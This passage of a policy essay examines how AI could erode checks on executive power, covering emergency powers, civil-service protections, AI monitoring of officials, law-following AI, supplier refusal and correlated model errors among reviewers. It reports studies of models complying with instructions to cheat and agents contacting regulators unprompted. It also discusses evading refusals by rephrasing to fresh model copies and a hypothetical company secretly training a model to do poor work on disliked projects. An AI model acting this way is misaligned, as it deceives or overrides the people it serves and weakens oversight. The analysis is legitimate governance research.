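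AI could make it easier for leaders to get around friction. A system that tracked people's phones and sent their locations to arrest teams would not need the police chief's cooperation, though it would still need soldiers willing to make the arrests.

The courts also acted, but much later. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him by eight votes to none, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* explains. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* records that the court first decided it could review a declaration of martial law. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. These rulings may deter the next president, but if the Constitutional Court had been the only check, martial law could have lasted for months.

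Friction therefore helped stop Yoon in South Korea, because he had to rely on many reluctant people and the Assembly could overrule him. Extra steps for the Assembly would have helped Yoon. Tunisia's president had more success in closing parliament in 2021 because the army supported him, so a fast legislature is not enough by itself.

### The American emergency tariffs

American courts also overruled a president's use of emergency powers, but they took more than a year to do so. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. The act allows the president to "regulate" imports but doesn't specifically mention tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

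In early 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the act to impose tariffs on both grounds. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) describes how quickly the rates changed. Trump set a tariff of at least 10 percent on all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. Within a week he raised the rate on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent, and the next day to 125 percent. With the drug tariffs, the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

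Congress holds the power to set tariffs, but it could end the emergencies only by passing a law, which Trump could veto. If he did and every senator voted, 34 of the 100 could keep an emergency in force. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers end an emergency without the president's signature. Congress changed this in 1985, after the Supreme Court ruled in another case that the chambers can't overturn executive decisions by themselves. Since then, presidents have been able to use the veto to protect their own emergency declarations, as in Moe and Howell's model.

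Five small businesses and 12 states sued over the tariffs in the Court of International Trade, which ruled for them in 2025. An appeals court agreed that August, but the tariffs stayed in force while the government appealed. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorize tariffs. By then importers had paid $166 billion in tariffs under the act.

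The government made its first tariff refund around May 11, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026). By August it had returned more than $115 billion, Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*. Thousands of importers, many of them small businesses, were still waiting in November because of technical errors, missing paperwork or a lack of lawyers. The government wanted to limit refunds to importers who had sued, while lawyers for more than 330,000 importers asked the court to order automatic refunds for everyone. Shoppers who had paid higher prices could get money back only if companies chose to pass on their refunds.

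The ruling did restrict the president. The administration imposed new tariffs within hours, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, but it had to use Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days. Trump could no longer raise a rate to 125 percent overnight. Courts can also order money returned, whereas they can't restore a demolished building or a lost election. Even so, the administration had the tariffs and their revenue for most of a year, along with bargaining power that the courts could not undo.

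South Korea's Assembly could act faster than a court because it could end martial law without deciding whether Yoon had broken the law. American judges reviewing the tariffs had to interpret a statute, hear the government's arguments and allow appeals. These steps make rulings more reliable, but they also let a president's policy stay in effect for a long time before courts stop it. Importers would have paid much less if courts had suspended the tariffs during the appeals, although the government would have lost revenue and bargaining power even if it eventually won. Whether to suspend a policy during appeals therefore depends on which mistake is harder to repair.

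### Orders without notice or comment

Trump could change tariffs overnight partly because the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make regulations, doesn't apply to the president. The Supreme Court established this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the 1990 census because of how officials counted federal employees living abroad, and it argued that the method was arbitrary. The Court ruled that the final decision belonged to the president, who is not an "agency" under the act, and that it would not apply the act to the president unless Congress had clearly said so.

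The exemption means that a president who holds a power directly can use it without a comment period, a 30-day wait or a written answer to critics. Courts can still decide whether an order breaks the Constitution or exceeds the president's authority, as they did with the tariffs, but they usually can't strike it down for poor reasoning alone. If a president ordered a road closed, opponents could argue that the law gave the president no power to close it, but they couldn't win by showing that the traffic figures were wrong.

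Congress gives many powers to specific agencies, and the president can't avoid the Administrative Procedure Act by signing their regulations for them. Agencies that carry out a presidential order usually have to follow the act too. Other laws require an investigation before the president acts. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, for instance, the commerce secretary must report that imports threaten national security before the president can restrict them.

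The president's exemption from agency procedures mattered less when White House staff could write only a limited number of detailed orders. With AI, a small group there could prepare thousands of pages of tariff schedules, sanctions or security rules and revise them every week. No evidence yet shows how far this has gone. But the added capacity gives presidents a reason to use powers that Congress assigned to them personally, because doing so avoids the comment periods and reviews that agencies face. Faster drafting inside agencies shortens only the incidental delay, while moving a decision to the president can also remove the delay required by law.

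### Whether AI could make emergencies permanent

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI could turn emergency powers into a normal way of governing. He writes that courts usually deferred to the president in past emergencies, and the main limit was that wars and crises ended. AI could remove this limit by letting hostile states continually find and attack weaknesses in power grids or banks. The justification for special powers would then persist because the threat would never clearly end.

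His example begins with an attack on American infrastructure. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in two days, but the systems stay on, ready for the next emergency. He adds that the president's own AI might assess the threats, leaving outsiders little way to check whether an emergency was real. He also expects competition with China to be used as a reason to avoid delays in Congress.

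American emergencies already last a long time without AI. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 in force. In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the oldest one under the 1977 act dates from the Iranian hostage crisis, more than four decades ago. Most Americans hardly notice these emergencies, which mainly support sanctions on foreigners. How long an emergency lasts therefore matters less than what it allows the government to do to its own citizens. These long emergencies weaken Rozenshtein's historical claim, but they make his scenario easier to believe, since the law already permits emergencies that never end.

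The tariff ruling came four months after his lecture and is evidence against automatic deference. In a part of the opinion joined by two other justices, Roberts rejected the argument that courts should read emergency laws more generously. But the Court relied on the difference between taxing and regulating imports, and it declined to define the limits of the president's other powers under the act. The act expressly lets the president investigate and block transactions involving foreign property. Financial screening after a foreign cyberattack would fit that language much better than tariffs did, so the ruling would do less to stop it.

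Rozenshtein also assumes that AI helps attackers more than defenders. That may be true for a while, but defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses, and he gives little evidence about which side will gain more over time. If defences catch up, a president would find it harder to argue that the danger is constant. A leader who wants the powers could still exaggerate the danger, especially if the evidence is secret.

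His argument is stronger on speed. South Korea's Assembly could vote down martial law within hours because Yoon announced it on television and soldiers had to force their way into a building. An order to switch on network monitoring needs few people to carry it out and may remain secret, so legislators might not know there was anything to vote on.

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress limit emergencies to 30 or 60 days unless it renews them. An emergency now continues if Congress can't agree, but under his proposal it would end. The parties at 35, 50 and 60 would then have to agree to keep the executive's policy rather than to remove it. Rozenshtein concedes that any president could veto such a law and that Congress would struggle to override the veto. A time limit would also do little against a leader with a loyal majority, which could keep renewing the emergency.

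## Government's dependence on many officials

A leader who gets past the vetoes and waiting periods still needs people to carry out the orders. A minister who wants to cut off a hostile charity's funding needs a lawyer to draft the letter, a manager to approve it and a clerk to stop the payments. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist.

### Why the number of people matters

Suppose carrying out an improper order takes 50 officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only 5 officials, each still with a 5 percent chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects rises to about 77 percent.

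The calculation assumes that every official is equally likely to object and that none of them influences the others. Leaders can change both.

| Assumption | Chance that none of 50 objects | Chance that none of 5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 5 percent chance of objecting | 8% | 77% |
| Loyal hiring cuts each official's chance to 1 percent | 61% | 95% |
| Half the time fear silences everyone; otherwise each has a 10 percent chance | 50% | 80% |

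In the last row, the average official is still 5 percent likely to object, but the same threat silences all 50 officials at once, so having that many helps much less. Courage can also spread, as it may have among the South Korean troops who stopped at rest areas on the night of martial law.

An official's refusal doesn't always stop an order. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Nixon succeeded that night because he needed only one willing official. But the refusals were public, and the outcry soon forced him to accept a new prosecutor.

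One official is enough to reveal a secret, but it may take several to stall a large office. If 50 officials each independently have a 5 percent chance of objecting, the chance that at least five object is only about 10 percent. Dependence on many officials therefore protects best against orders that a leader has to keep secret.

### How officials react to a threatening government

Most of the recent American evidence concerns fear and resignations, since officials who quietly stall an order rarely report doing so. *Slaughter's Silence* (Bednar, 2026) compares surveys of federal employees. In 2024, 72 percent believed they could report violations of law without fear of reprisal. In a later survey, only 22.5 percent were confident they could report a suspected violation without retaliation. The questions differed slightly, but a fall this large is hard to explain by wording alone. The share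 who thought their agency would not tolerate favoritism or political coercion fell from 56 to 25.2 percent.

In the later survey, about 80 percent of employees still trusted their colleagues, while only about 10 percent trusted their workplace's political leaders. An employee thinking of objecting therefore still has colleagues to talk to. The surveys measure what employees expect, though, and some who fear retaliation will report a crime anyway.

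Officials can also leave. Bednar mentions preliminary research suggesting that employees who expect to lose their job protections leave before the president acts. Departures weaken the safeguard most when the people who leave are the ones most likely to object. Suppose 10 of the 50 officials are unusually principled and have a 20 percent chance of objecting, while the other 40 have a 1.25 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, and the chance that nobody objects is about 6 percent. If the principled 10 resign and ordinary officials replace them, the chance that nobody objects rises to 53 percent, even if the government made no effort to hire loyalists.

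The American Institute of Physics reports that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026. It also cites an estimate by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service that the number of political appointees across the government grew in President Trump's second term. Nobody knows how many of those who left would have objected to an improper order.

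Courts struggle to repair this kind of loss. Judge William Alsup ruled that the administration had unlawfully dismissed thousands of recently hired employees, but he did not order agencies to take them back. He wrote that the employees had found other work, their agencies had reorganised, and "too much water has passed under the bridge".

### How well American law protects officials

Officials are less likely to refuse an order if they can be fired for refusing. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. A statute let him remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he claimed none of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that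 had allowed it. The majority relied heavily on *Myers*, the postmaster case in which Brandeis had defended friction in dissent.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, are an exception because the Court upheld their protection the same day.

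Carrying out orders depends much more on the people below the commissioners, and the Court didn't settle whether they keep their protection from dismissal. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 lets agencies dismiss most of them only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". Bednar thinks the best reading of *Slaughter* leaves this protection intact. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove "subordinates", a word that could include a border guard or a benefits clerk. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority "studiously ignores" what this means for the civil service.

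Two courts have since ruled for officials who lost their jobs. In July 2025, Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for almost ten years and the daughter of a former FBI director whom Trump regards as an enemy, received an email dismissing her under Article II of the Constitution, which covers presidential power. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Jesse Furman (2026) considered whether Congress may limit the removal of career prosecutors. *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ's Workforce* (Lorrain, 2026) reports that Furman ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered the department to reinstate Comey with back pay, and that the department appealed. The ruling came 15 months after the email.

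The other case concerned Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. In 2020 the head of its parent agency dismissed several network chiefs, and Congress responded by requiring a separate board to approve any such dismissal. Trump fired six of the board's seven members in 2025. The agency then told the broadcaster's director, Michael Abramowitz, to take a management job in Greenville, North Carolina, and removed him when he didn't accept. In *Abramowitz v. Lake* (2026), Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote for a federal appeals court in November that the law requiring the board's approval was consistent with Article II, and that the agency had broken it.

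These rulings show that *Slaughter* didn't end job protection for every official below the top. But most dismissed employees must first take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose own members Trump may now be able to dismiss at will. The board ruled that the president could remove two immigration judges at will, and the full Federal Circuit has agreed to review that decision, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*.

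Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump also signed an executive order creating Schedule Policy/Career, a class of career jobs that influence policy and whose holders agencies can dismiss at will. A February 2026 regulation implements the order, and its text in the Federal Register cites greater accountability to the president as a reason for the change. Employees in these jobs lose the right to appeal to an independent body, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* explains.

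On June 3 Trump moved about 8,000 employees into the new class. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) counted more than 4,800 positions in 54 major agencies. The administration had first estimated that the class would cover 50,000 employees. Bednar suspects it began with a smaller group to improve its chances in the lawsuits against the policy.

The eight thousand positions make up less than half a percent of the federal workforce, but 97 percent of them are at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. Many of the people who hold them supervise others, and many are lawyers or personnel managers, so a large share of orders passes through them. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews other agencies' rules, moved 137 positions in a workforce of 518. The list also includes epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose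 link to policymaking is less obvious.

### Whether AI makes central control practical

Even a president who could dismiss every official could not watch them all. Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* argues that this practical limit has mattered more than the law. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this by supervising nearly three million employees, which no White House staff could do.

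Reducing the government's dependence on officials would start with monitoring them. In 2025 DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the government could use the same method to search emails and messages for signs of disloyalty. Employees have little legal privacy at work, and the government runs their email systems.

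The White House could then train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts and have it check officials' work against the president's likely wishes. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein describes an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before making any decision. Someone would regularly show the president a sample of its answers and correct it. The president would in effect have an opinion on thousands of matters that no president ever thinks about, such as wetland permits and organic labels.

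AI could also replace officials who decide individual cases, such as benefit claims, immigration status and import fees. Rozenshtein guesses that such decisions make up perhaps 99 percent of executive actions by number. Officials now can't pursue every violation, so they have to choose among them, which gives them room for mercy. If software identified every person who had overstayed a visa and drafted the papers, officers might simply carry out its instructions.

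Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes reliably within three to five years. He gave the example of a second American strike on a boat off Venezuela, which Trump said afterwards he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. Goldsmith also worried about losing what officials learn from arguing with each other. Rozenshtein then defended a more modest claim, that making the executive even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal, and Goldsmith found this much more plausible.

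But even imperfect monitoring may be enough for a leader who wants to gather power, because such a leader needs obedience on only a few important orders. Officials who believe that software reads their messages will be more careful about whom they confide in, even if the software is bad at spotting dissent. The last row of the table covers this case, in which a shared fear makes 50 officials little more of a safeguard than a handful.

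*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) goes further. It warns that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, and that AI systems able to do the work of officials and soldiers could remove this need if they were loyal to one leader. No past case can confirm this argument, because it concerns AI more capable than any that governments were using when the paper was written. But it does follow from the refusal calculation. If AI can also replace the last 5 officials, the chance that anyone objects depends entirely on what the AI does.

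### Whether AI would refuse

Experiments on small-scale cheating give some idea of how AI responds to bad instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they could instead give a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to, only 12 to 16 percent chose to be honest.

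A minister could lead a system to accuse innocent people just by telling it to recover as much money as possible from benefit fraud. A human investigator given that target might notice that meeting it requires doing so, and complain.

Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either for another person or for a large language model. When the instructions called for complete dishonesty, the models were far more likely than people to comply. Adding a prohibition to the model's instructions reduced cheating, especially if it named the exact kind of cheating, but usually didn't eliminate it. In a government, the person writing the instructions may want the rule broken, and would then have little reason to add a prohibition.

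The amounts at stake were small, and the models are now old. Newer models may refuse more often, and a model that misreports a die roll might still refuse to help arrest an opposition leader. But the experiments show that we can't assume an AI will have the scruples of the official it replaces.

Some AI models report their users for misconduct. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents staged evidence of misconduct during another task. Some agents contacted outsiders such as regulators without being asked, and how often they did so varied widely between families of models. Agents were much more likely to report when told to act morally, and less likely when given a more complex task or a detailed workflow. Government systems usually have detailed workflows, so these results suggest that AI whistleblowing would be rare there unless someone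 deliberately encouraged it.

An official who refuses a request remembers it and can describe it to a court years later. If an AI refuses, the user can often rephrase the request and try again with a fresh copy that has no memory of the first attempt. A model that refuses 95 percent of the time would then probably comply within a few dozen tries, unless someone was reading its records.

Fifty copies of one model are also much less independent than fifty people. If the developer trains the model to help with an unlawful arrest, every copy will probably help. If the developer trains it firmly to refuse, a leader could face a whole workforce that refuses, which has never happened with a human civil service. AI could therefore make the protection that comes from needing many officials much weaker or much stronger, depending on choices made by the few people who build and configure the systems.

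### AI that obeys the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would be loyal to their user and break the law whenever it helped. They think the case for law-following agents is especially strong in government, where an agent could use the state's powers to do serious harm and legal rules are often the main protection for citizens. Developers can build duties to obey the law and refuse illegal orders into an agent even if it isn't a legal person.

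Rozenshtein supports the idea but notes that nobody has settled how to teach a model what following the law means. Some cases are easy. Almost every lawyer would agree, for example, that police may not torture a suspect. The emergency tariffs were harder, because it took a year of litigation to establish that they were illegal, and three Supreme Court justices still disagreed. An AI asked to collect them in early 2025 would have had to guess. An AI that refused whenever it had doubts would block many lawful policies, but one that accepted whatever the government's lawyers told it would not restrain the government.

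A sensible compromise is for the AI to refuse only what is clearly illegal and to follow court rulings immediately. The second part could matter a lot. Tunisia's president ignored rulings against him because nobody would enforce them. If his ministries had run on software that stopped as soon as a court ordered it to, he would have had to replace the software before he could ignore a ruling.

An AI also has to know the facts to recognize an illegal request. A user can falsely claim to have a warrant, or split an illegal job into parts that look harmless. One agent might compile a list of journalists, another find their addresses and a third plan visits by tax inspectors. The 50 officials in a ministry can be misled in the same way, but they talk to each other over lunch and may work out what the parts add up to.

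The greatest limit of law-following AI as a safeguard is that executive aggrandizement is mostly legal. Hungary's parliament passed the law that lowered judges' retirement age, and a law-following AI would have sent out the notices on time. It would help far more against a leader like South Korea's Yoon, who gave unlawful orders, than against one like Orbán, who changed the law first. It might even help a leader like Orbán, because it would carry out the new laws without delay.

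O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal for law-following AI works only if the government installs such a model. A leader planning to break the law would prefer a different one, and could have staff retrain a model that anyone can download. The proposal therefore needs a rule about which systems a government may use, and people outside the executive who can check those systems.

### Suppliers that refuse

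Governments buy most of their advanced AI from private companies, which can set conditions on its use. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested this ability. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract allowed many national security uses but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

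Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused two days later. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

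The decision also restricted how defense contractors could use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

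The dispute shows that a company can refuse and make the disagreement public, which an official who needs the salary may be afraid to do. The refusal also caused some delay, because the Pentagon needed time to replace Claude. But a government can look for other suppliers and needs only one to agree, whereas a single objection may stop an order that needs 50 officials. If five suppliers each independently have an even chance of refusing a particular use, the chance that all five refuse is only about 3 percent.

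The Pentagon's response probably makes other suppliers less likely to refuse, because they have now seen what can happen to a company that does. Refusal also requires the supplier to keep control of the model. DOGE used Llama 2, which anyone can download, and Rozenshtein notes that its developer, Meta, therefore had no way to object. Supplier refusal protects citizens well only when a government depends on one company, and that dependence is dangerous for other reasons.

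### Whether unelected people should block elected leaders

Voters choose the president, but they can't vote out a personnel manager or a software company. The majority in *Slaughter* made the constitutional version of this argument, that the president answers to the people and subordinates do so only if the president can remove them. James Madison made the same case in the First Congress in 1789. He wanted ambition to counteract ambition between the branches but not within the executive, where he defended a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officer up to the president and from the president to the community.

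Friction among officials also hides who is responsible. If a promised policy never arrives, voters can't tell whether the president abandoned it or 50 people quietly delayed it. Trump makes a cruder version of this complaint when he says a "deep state" resisted his agenda, and his June order calls the new class of posts "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". The same objection applies to companies. Hegseth's position, as Eastman (2026) summarizes it in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

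Bednar replies that job protection both restrains and helps presidents. Studies find that most officials see their role as giving appointees candid information and leaving the decision to them. An official who fears dismissal gives worse advice, which leads the president to make worse decisions. Bednar also cites evidence that whether presidents achieve their goals depends more on an agency's capacity than on their control over it. Congress passed the laws that protect officials, so an official who relies on them is hardly defying democracy.

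This reply works well for advice and for reporting crimes, but it doesn't justify an official who stalls a lawful policy because they dislike it. Livermore would defend some such delays, but his argument would apply equally to an official who delayed a clean air rule and one who delayed a purge. Open refusal is much easier to defend. An official who refuses in writing, resigns or tells a legislative committee gives voters and courts information they wouldn't otherwise have, and the president can still look for someone else to do the job.

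Anthropic's limits pass this test because they were in the contract and the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. The Pentagon was entitled to stop buying Claude for the same reason. The Pentagon's restrictions on contractors are harder to justify unless the security risk was real, and the judges disagreed about whether it was. A company that secretly trained its model to do poor work on projects it disliked would fail the test, even if its cause was good, because nobody could vote on, sue over or argue against a refusal they didn't know about.

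## Whether the checks stay independent and equally equipped

If officials carry out a harmful order and every supplier cooperates, bodies outside the ministry may still stop the order. A legislative committee can question the minister, an auditor can examine the records and a court can hear a challenge. Several reviewers catch far more problems than one does, but only if they make different mistakes and have the time and skill to review the order properly. AI could make either condition easier or harder to meet.

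### Why several reviewers catch more than one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gives the standard model of how the arrangement of reviewers affects how often they accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a *polyarchy* one approval is enough. Checks on a government mostly work like a hierarchy, since a measure has to survive the ministry's lawyers, the legislature and the courts.

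Suppose a proposal needs approval from three reviewers, who each misjudge 20 percent of both good and bad proposals. If their mistakes are independent, a bad proposal passes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time, and a good one passes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent of the time.

| Reviewers | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent, each wrong 20% of the time | 0.8% | 51% |
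| Three that repeat the errors of one AI system, wrong 20% of the time | 20% | 80% |
| Three independent, each wrong 5% of the time | 0.01% | 86% |
| Three that repeat the errors of one AI system, wrong 5% of the time | 5% | 95% |

If all three reviewers rely on the same AI system and repeat its errors, the second and third reviews add nothing, and bad proposals pass 25 times as often. A government might welcome the change, because more of its good proposals pass too. If each reviewer instead uses AI to become 95 percent accurate and stays independent, the checks stop more bad proposals and fewer good ones.

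Even if the three reviewers rely on the shared system for only one proposal in ten and judge the rest independently, 2.7 percent of bad proposals pass, more than three times as many as if they judged every proposal independently.

A shared system would do no harm as far as honest mistakes go if it were accurate enough. With an error rate of 0.8 percent, it would stop as many bad proposals as the three independent people in the first row and pass almost every good one. But this assumes that a government doesn't know in advance which proposals will pass. A ministry with the same system as the court could privately test drafts until it found a wording that the system accepted, which it can't do with a judge.

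The model also covers only errors of judgment. A legislator who approves a bad measure out of party loyalty may have fully understood it, so better tools wouldn't change the vote.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies share many of their errors, so buying from different suppliers may not keep reviewers fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A government that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may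 therefore get less variety than it expects.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same problem in legal questions. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. A court that followed the majority would therefore have been wrong on about 14 percent of the questions even though at least one model had answered them correctly.

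Newer and stronger models don't seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well models judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The paper calculates the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. For these three models, that is about 1.4. If two models each err 8 percent of the time and their errors have this correlation, the second catches only about 40 percent of the first one's mistakes, while an independent model of the same quality would catch 92 percent.

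People share errors too, but apparently less than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

Some of this overlap may arise because any two reviewers tend to fail on the same hard questions, even if they have nothing else in common. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, and the excess agreement shrank a great deal and in some cases reversed. They couldn't conclude that the models were independent, because if every model in a sample has the same weakness, the questions that expose it also look hard.

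If a ministry's model and a court's model both fail on the same hard cases, those errors get past both checks, whatever the reason for the overlap. But if the models fail together because the cases are hard, human reviewers might have failed on them together too, which weakens the contrast between models and people.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models wrote and picked varied groups of five. Under a majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker, downloadable models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The three leading models from different companies still voted slightly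 more accurately on one of the two datasets, so variety can reduce accuracy.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to one body reviewing another's work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. The study is small, and the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different. Still, the result gives a court some reason to avoid reviewing a regulation with the same model that wrote it.

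Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that common objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a type fail, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which studied job applications, found that applicants could be rejected across employers that used the same vendor.

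In government, the danger of shutting people out arises mainly on appeal. Suppose a ministry, a tribunal and a court each wrongly refuse 20 percent of valid benefit claims. If they judge independently, the chance that all three will refuse a valid claim is 0.8 percent. If they all repeat one system's errors, the chance is 20 percent, and appealing never corrects a wrong refusal. A single good system might treat claimants more consistently, but a government that chooses one should keep at least one stage of appeal that doesn't use it.

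### When human sign-off catches errors

Governments usually respond to worries about AI errors by having an official approve each decision. But officials have good reason to defer to the AI. Suppose it decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 5 percent of them wrong, and an official who judges each claim afresh is right 80 percent of the time. The official will disagree with the AI on 400 of its 500 errors, but also on 1,900 of its 9,500 correct decisions. The official is therefore wrong in 83 percent of their disagreements.

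Officials who notice this will learn to approve whatever the system recommends, and the habit makes more sense as the system improves. But then nobody is looking for the other kind of problem, in which someone has deliberately set up the system to refuse the wrong people. Sending the 2,300 disagreements to a second person for a closer look makes better use of the official's judgment and takes much less work than reviewing all 10,000 claims again.

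In practice, people both accept bad advice and ignore good advice. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles difficult questions about food stamps. Those without AI got 49 percent right. Nearly perfect AI suggestions raised this by 27 percentage points. But on the easiest questions, wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two thirds. On the hardest questions, caseworkers scored only 65 percent even with a chatbot that was always right.

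Small obstacles also discourage corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. DOGE's regulation tool likewise required more writing to oppose a deletion than to agree to it.

The source of a mistake can also affect whether people correct it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that people overseeing recommendations were less likely to adjust those with large errors than those with small ones, so officials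 who behave this way would be a weaker check on the larger errors.

Experts doing their own jobs seem to do better than these experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that nine studies reported *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, and four did not. All four tested experts on work that fitted their jobs. Other studies that did this still found the bias, but much less of it. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found cadets at the US military academy less prone to the bias than the general public.

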